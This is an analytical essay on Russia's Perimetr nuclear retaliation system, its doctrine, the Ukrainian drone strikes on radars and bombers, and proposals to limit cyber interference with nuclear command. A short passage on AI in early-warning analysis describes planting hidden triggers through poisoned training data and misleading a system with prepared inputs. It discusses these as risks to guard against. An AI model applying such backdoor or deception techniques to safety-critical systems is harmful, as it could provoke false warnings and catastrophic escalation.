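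### The bunker in the Urals

In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, reported that Russia had rebuilt a secret command bunker connected with Perimetr. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million Russian military procurement documents that the outlet collected with the other two. They show thousands of orders since 2018 for "Object 1335", a complex inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen. The orders include enough steel for three Eiffel Towers.

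The evidence on how Perimetr (“Dead Hand”) works comes from articles by two Russian officers, retired major general Viktor Khalin and colonel Y. Andreyev, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimetr's automation on trial duty at the facility, and Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

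Khalin helped develop Perimetr and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He distinguishes between two modes, as the exiled Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky explains in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026). In "automated" mode, an officer in the bunker makes the final decision. In "automatic" mode, which the leadership must first switch on, the sequence can run without that officer once the programmed conditions are met.

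Podvig rejects the word "reactivated" because he concludes, from a chronology of the site that the Dossier Center found on a poster, that the facility never shut down. Topychkanov had written that Russia froze Perimetr in 1995 and that the missile forces' commander confirmed in 2011 that it was working again. Podvig adds that an automatic mode was already possible in the 1980s, although a Soviet document shows that the system did not run that way at the time. This is in tension with a 2006 post, quoted by The Insider, in which he wrote that Perimetr "did not and does not have" an automatic response. Russian officials have not explained the upgrade, and the business news site BFM.ru (2026) reports that a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences considers the foreign coverage mostly conjecture.

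Khalin's claim conflicts less with Topychkanov's account than it first seems to. Topychkanov described a human in the loop as the basis of Perimetr but added that the system allowed "fully automated operation". In the sequence he describes, people can answer a request or cancel the process, but if nobody answers, the system proceeds without them. Khalin does contradict the account in Podvig's 2001 book, in which the command missiles launch only on a human order.

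Podvig doubts that having a person take the final step matters much, since a wire could replace an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on. But he also recounts that when the missile forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command by mistake, only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. People who doubt their instruments are a defence against a cyber attack that falsifies the readings, and automatic mode would remove the last of these people. That could make a great deal of difference in a crisis, though it should make none in peacetime, when the leadership would not have switched the mode on.

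### AI and the warning data

Podvig himself worries about automation at an earlier stage, when computers assess the early-warning data and Russia's leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Karasev argues that AI could help at that stage, because better analysis of sensor data would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch on warning and faster processing would leave more time.

AI could also give an attacker a new system to deceive. Karasev explains that someone who tampers with an AI system's training data can plant a hidden trigger, so that a particular pattern later produces a response the attacker chose. Someone who knows a finished system's weaknesses can also mislead it with specially prepared inputs. Ordinary cyber security doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to break into anything. Boulanin's SIPRI volume includes a similar warning about early-warning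 systems, and adds that AI could produce fake audio or video orders to trick weapon operators. Stefanovich objected to the false-warning scenario because he thought it very improbable that many separate sensors would all give the same false picture. But if one AI system interpreted them all, an attacker might need to fool only that system.

Karasev calls any assessment hypothetical because nobody has experience with these technologies in nuclear command. His estimate of what a serious attack requires dates from 2020, before AI models could find and exploit software flaws. These models can now do some of the work that once needed a team of specialists, though an attacker would still have to learn how a closed and secret Russian network is built.

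## Is the warning credible, and what do analysts propose?

No cyber attack is publicly known to have disabled part of Russia's nuclear command, so Moscow's response has not been directly tested. The closest comparisons are Ukraine's drone strikes on early-warning radars in May 2024 and on bomber bases in June 2025, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either.

### The strikes on radars and bombers

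On 23 May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit the early-warning station at Armavir, in southern Russia, which has two large radars. Three days later a drone attacked another early-warning radar near Orsk, close to the border with Kazakhstan. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir but did not show whether the radar still worked. The radar near Orsk seems to have avoided serious damage.

The 2020 Basic Principles were then in force, and Stefanovich had listed early-warning systems among the facilities that 19(c) protects. The War Zone, an American defence news site, soon pointed out that the Armavir strike might meet the condition in 19(c). Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former head of the space agency, blamed Washington and warned that such attacks could destroy strategic stability. American officials told Kyiv they were concerned. The Russian government does not appear to have invoked 19(c)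 in public.

The second case occurred under the 2024 text. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks it had brought deep into Russia to attack airfields housing long-range bombers. Russia's Defence Ministry acknowledged attacks in five regions, from Murmansk in the north-west to Amur in the far east, and called them terrorism. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten of them. Russian officials said they could repair the damaged planes.

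Several pro-war Russian commentators argued that an attack on strategic aircraft gave Russia grounds to use nuclear weapons. Keith Kellogg, President Donald Trump's envoy for Ukraine at the time, thought the risk had risen sharply because Ukraine had struck part of Russia's nuclear forces. Putin told Trump by phone that Russia would have to respond. A few days later, Russia fired a large salvo of conventional missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities.

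### Was the condition met?

The simplest explanation for Russia's restraint is that neither attack met the condition in 19(c). The loss of a facility has to lead to the breakdown of the nuclear response, and neither loss came close to causing that. The Armavir radars face south, while American land-based missiles would arrive over the Arctic. Losing one would open a gap that a submarine might exploit, but Russia would still have its satellites and its northern radars. Bombers matter even less to a fast response, since missiles on land and in submarines carry most of Russia's deployed strategic warheads and can be launched without them. The new condition (e), on mass air attack, didn't apply to the 2025 strikes either, because it covers weapons that cross the Russian border and these drones took off inside Russia.

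Alternatively, Moscow may have thought a condition was met and still decided against a nuclear strike. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made a similar claim in a law journal in November 2026. According to Vesti, a Russian state news site, he wrote that Ukraine and Western countries had in several cases "formally" created situations in which Russia allows for a nuclear strike. He added that the president always weighs all the factors and asks whether the response would be proportionate to the harm actually done. According to the business newspaper Kommersant, he also wrote that Russia never decided to use nuclear weapons in the war because it had no need to.

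This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks. Medvedev did not name the cases in the passage that Vesti quotes, so the radars and bombers may not be among them. He also has a motive to say that Russia had grounds to strike and held back, since this keeps its threats credible and makes its inaction look generous. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, notes that Medvedev holds limited direct power and has raised the prospect of a nuclear strike on Kyiv several times.

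The two explanations are compatible, because paragraph 19 permits nuclear use but doesn't require it. Together they rule out the crudest interpretation of the text, that any damage to nuclear infrastructure leads to a nuclear response, but they don't show where the real threshold is. If the condition in 19(c) was never met, Russia's restraint is not evidence of what Moscow would do if it were.

### Why a cyber attack could be different

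The main reason to fear the loss of an early-warning radar is that it may be the start of a missile attack. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not destroy Russia's nuclear forces with missiles, so damage to a radar by Ukraine gives Russia less reason to fear such an attack. If the United States shut down the same radar through its software, Russian commanders would have to consider whether a missile attack on their nuclear forces would follow.

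Russia could also assess the drone damage within hours by counting burnt aircraft and inspecting a radar building, and Ukraine took credit for the 2025 operation. After a cyber attack, technicians might not know for days which systems the intruder had reached, or whether those that still worked would keep working. A flaw in shared software could also affect every radar, whereas a drone damages only the one it hits.

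Other differences suggest that Russia would show more restraint. A nuclear-armed attacker could retaliate in kind, which gives Moscow a much stronger reason to hold back than it had with Ukraine. A cyber attack may also be secret and reversible, so Russia could repair the network and say nothing, whereas it could hardly hide burning bombers. The Ukrainian cases are therefore a poor guide to whether Russia would escalate or hold back. They provide very little evidence that the United States could safely hack Russian nuclear command, and it would be very risky to assume so because of them.

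### The argument over Russia's threats in 2026

Specialists were still arguing in 2026 about how seriously to take Russian nuclear statements in general, and only part of that debate bears on attacks against nuclear forces and their command. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) treats Russia's published doctrine as a restraint on Russia itself.

In February 2022 Putin threatened anyone who interfered in Ukraine and then raised the readiness of the strategic nuclear forces. The UN General Assembly deplored the move. Russian officials denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and cited the restrictive conditions in their doctrine as proof. That autumn, while retreating, Russia annexed the Ukrainian regions it held. Podvig thinks the annexation looked like an attempt to present the loss of those regions as a threat to Russia's existence. Hardly any government accepted this.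 The leaders of China, India and Germany, among others, spoke out against nuclear use, and Russia stated that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation".

That sentence makes a broad reading of 19(c) harder to defend, and it is hard to reconcile with Medvedev's article. According to Vesti, he reads the Basic Principles as in effect permitting a preventive strike if Russia's existence is at stake or if an enemy has done it "unacceptable damage". Paragraph 19 does not include the damage condition.

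Under the 2020 document, only condition 19(d) required a threat to the state's existence, so Russia could invoke 19(c) without arguing that it faced one. Podvig therefore overstates when he writes that the document left the key element of the policy unchanged and that Russia could use nuclear weapons only in response to an existential threat.

His broader argument still applies to a cyber attack, perhaps with more force. Podvig notes that even Sergey Karaganov, a prominent Russian advocate of nuclear strikes on NATO, conceded in 2024 that Moscow would first have to explain itself to the non-Western countries it calls the "World Majority". Russia would find it very hard to explain a nuclear strike as a response to malicious code. It would have to show that the code existed, came from the accused state and had crippled the nuclear response, and the proof would be inside Russia's most secret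 networks. But this kind of political pressure takes weeks to build, so it would do little in a crisis that lasted an hour.

Stulberg (2026), in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, is less reassured. He counts well over a hundred Russian nuclear threats since February 2022 and accepts that Russia's actions have fallen conspicuously short of them. Many observers concluded that the threats were hollow, but Stulberg thinks Russian setbacks and Ukraine's deep strikes have since put that conclusion in doubt. The attacks on strategic bombers showed that aircraft at their usual bases are vulnerable, even though the attacks were small and intermittent, nothing like the surprise first strike that planners used to imagine. He worries that if enough such attacks wear down Russia's nuclear forces, its leaders might come to think a preventive nuclear strike on a non-nuclear enemy was worth the risk.

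This possibility complicates the finding that neither Ukrainian operation met the condition. No single strike so far has disrupted Russia's nuclear response, but a long series of strikes or a slow campaign of network intrusions could do so without any one attack that an outsider would recognise as decisive. However, Stulberg does not estimate how much damage would be enough, and Russia's nuclear forces are far larger than the part Ukraine has hit.

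According to a report by Ian Anthony for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, summarised in *Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl* (Delaryd 2026), Russian planners have traditionally distinguished local, regional and large-scale wars. They expected to win in Ukraine, a local war, without nuclear weapons, but their doctrine leaves room for nuclear use in a regional war against NATO members. This would be another reason to treat Russia's patience with Ukrainian drones as a weak guide to how it would respond to an American cyber attack.

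Anthony finds that the war has blurred these categories, because Russia increasingly describes it as a struggle against Europe or the West as a whole. He believes a serious internal debate about the role of nuclear weapons is under way. He also expects Moscow to create uncertainty through rhetoric, exercises and the release of official documents. If that is right, the Basic Principles are partly a way to apply pressure, and the vagueness of 19(c) is useful to Russia even if nobody in Moscow has decided what it covers.

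Two other analyses also warn against taking threats at face value. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) presents Putin as wanting to coerce rather than fight a nuclear war. In *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong*, Cunningham and Ven Bruusgaard (2026) examine misperception and identify ways in which major powers might use nuclear weapons first but often won't. Even if Putin is bluffing, a cyber attack would still be dangerous because a leader who doesn't want nuclear war can be wrong about whether one has started.

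### Promises not to interfere

Nearly all the proposals for reducing this danger start from the idea that nuclear powers should not interfere with one another's nuclear command systems. In its 2023 report, NTI puts this first among six recommendations to Washington and Moscow. NTI's version would cover the weapons and their delivery systems as well as command, communications and warning systems.

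Stefanovich had already explained in 2019 why such a promise would be hard to get. He argued that all nuclear powers want to prevent accidental interference with nuclear weapons, but they disagree about deliberate operations by government services against a likely enemy. A state that hopes to stop enemy missiles before launch, or just to read the other side's orders, will not want to give up its access. He therefore doubted that states would fully adopt the new rules of behaviour NTI was proposing.

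Checking compliance is the other difficulty. Because the same tool can spy or sabotage, a ban on sabotage alone would leave every discovered intrusion open to dispute. A ban on all intrusion would be far clearer, since any foreign code in the network would break it, but intelligence services would have to give up some of their most valuable targets. Inspectors couldn't verify compliance without access to the networks each side most wants to hide. NTI concedes that reliable verification may be impossible, and suggests that the two countries rely on transparency, shared information and guidelines for responsible behaviour.

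Soviet and American arms treaties set a precedent of sorts by forbidding interference with "national technical means", chiefly the satellites that each country used to check the other's compliance. The European Leadership Network, introducing a survey of Russian writing on AI and nuclear weapons, notes that experts have considered extending this commitment explicitly to cyber attacks. It recommends that states discuss which targets should be off-limits. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because both sides needed those satellites to make their treaties work, and the last of the treaties, New START, expired in early 2026.

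### A list of what not to touch

In 2020 Stefanovich proposed a more modest plan for the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. They would acknowledge the consequences of interfering with nuclear command and state their wish to avoid it. They would also try to define the parts of their nuclear forces where any interference might bring nuclear retaliation. They would not need to single out cyber attacks. Some states might, for example, say they would regard electronic deception of early-warning radars as a serious threat.

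He adds two principles. The five should avoid acquiring weapons or making statements that look like an attempt to take away another's ability to retaliate. If one of them still feared a particular capability, its owner would have to explain what it was for.

Such a list would answer the complaint that 19(c) is hopelessly vague, and it would help an attacker who wanted to avoid a catastrophe. It would also show a less scrupulous attacker where to aim. Russia has another reason to refuse, because it treats an adversary's uncertainty as part of deterrence. A partial list could do harm if others took it as permission to attack anything not on it. Stefanovich sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. By 2020 the great powers had accused one another of so much hacking and election meddling that "cyber" had become a toxic subject, and he expected no quick breakthrough.

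His smaller ideas from 2019 would be easier to carry out. He suggests a shared glossary, a joint handbook of good practice, and exercises that include likely adversaries, so that officers can practise using emergency channels. Each country can also protect itself by training the staff of its nuclear forces and checking foreign components for hidden hardware. These measures would not restrain a determined attacker, but they could make an accident less likely.

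### Finding out who did it

Other proposals deal with attribution. The 2017 Carnegie chapter favours shared rules for detecting cyber attacks and tracing their source. Karasev wants Russia and the United States to work together on threats from third parties, which makes sense if a small country or terrorist group could set the two against each other. Stefanovich proposes that the five powers discuss procedures for attribution and the "dissection" of cyber weapons.

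The two governments share an interest in avoiding a nuclear war caused by a third party's malware. They could build on a 1971 agreement in which the Soviet Union and the United States promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. But tracing an intrusion together would require Russia to show American specialists code from its command network, which would reveal how the network works and what its defenders failed to notice. If the United States was not responsible for the intrusion, it might be able to prove this only by disclosing what its own hackers had been doing elsewhere.

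### Changing procedures and threats

One of NTI's less familiar recommendations is that any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent should need approval at the same level as nuclear use, which in practice means the president. This is perhaps the most useful idea in the report, because either country could adopt it alone and it would reduce the chance of a military cyber unit accidentally entering a nuclear network during a lesser operation. But it depends on planners knowing which networks matter, and they may not know this when systems are shared. The other country also could not confirm that the rule existed.

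NTI also wants both countries to eliminate policies that threaten a nuclear response to cyber attack, the opposite of Romashkina's 2020 proposal that Russia spell out its response. Moscow could reply that it has no such policy, because 19(c) never mentions cyber attacks. A real change would require Russia to state publicly that the clause excludes them, and it would gain little from doing so while it believed that others were preparing to hack its forces.

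The experts behind these proposals held most of their discussions in 2020 and 2021, and NTI published the result more than a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By then Washington had broken off its official strategic stability dialogue with Moscow. Shortly before a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) reported that Russia was calling for new talks on strategic stability but would accept further progress on nuclear risks only if American support for Ukraine changed. NTI hoped for outcomes that included talks on cyber, space and AI risks and a commitment to human control over decisions on nuclear use.

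The summit produced less than that. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement included no steps for managing those risks. The five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed the same wording in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.
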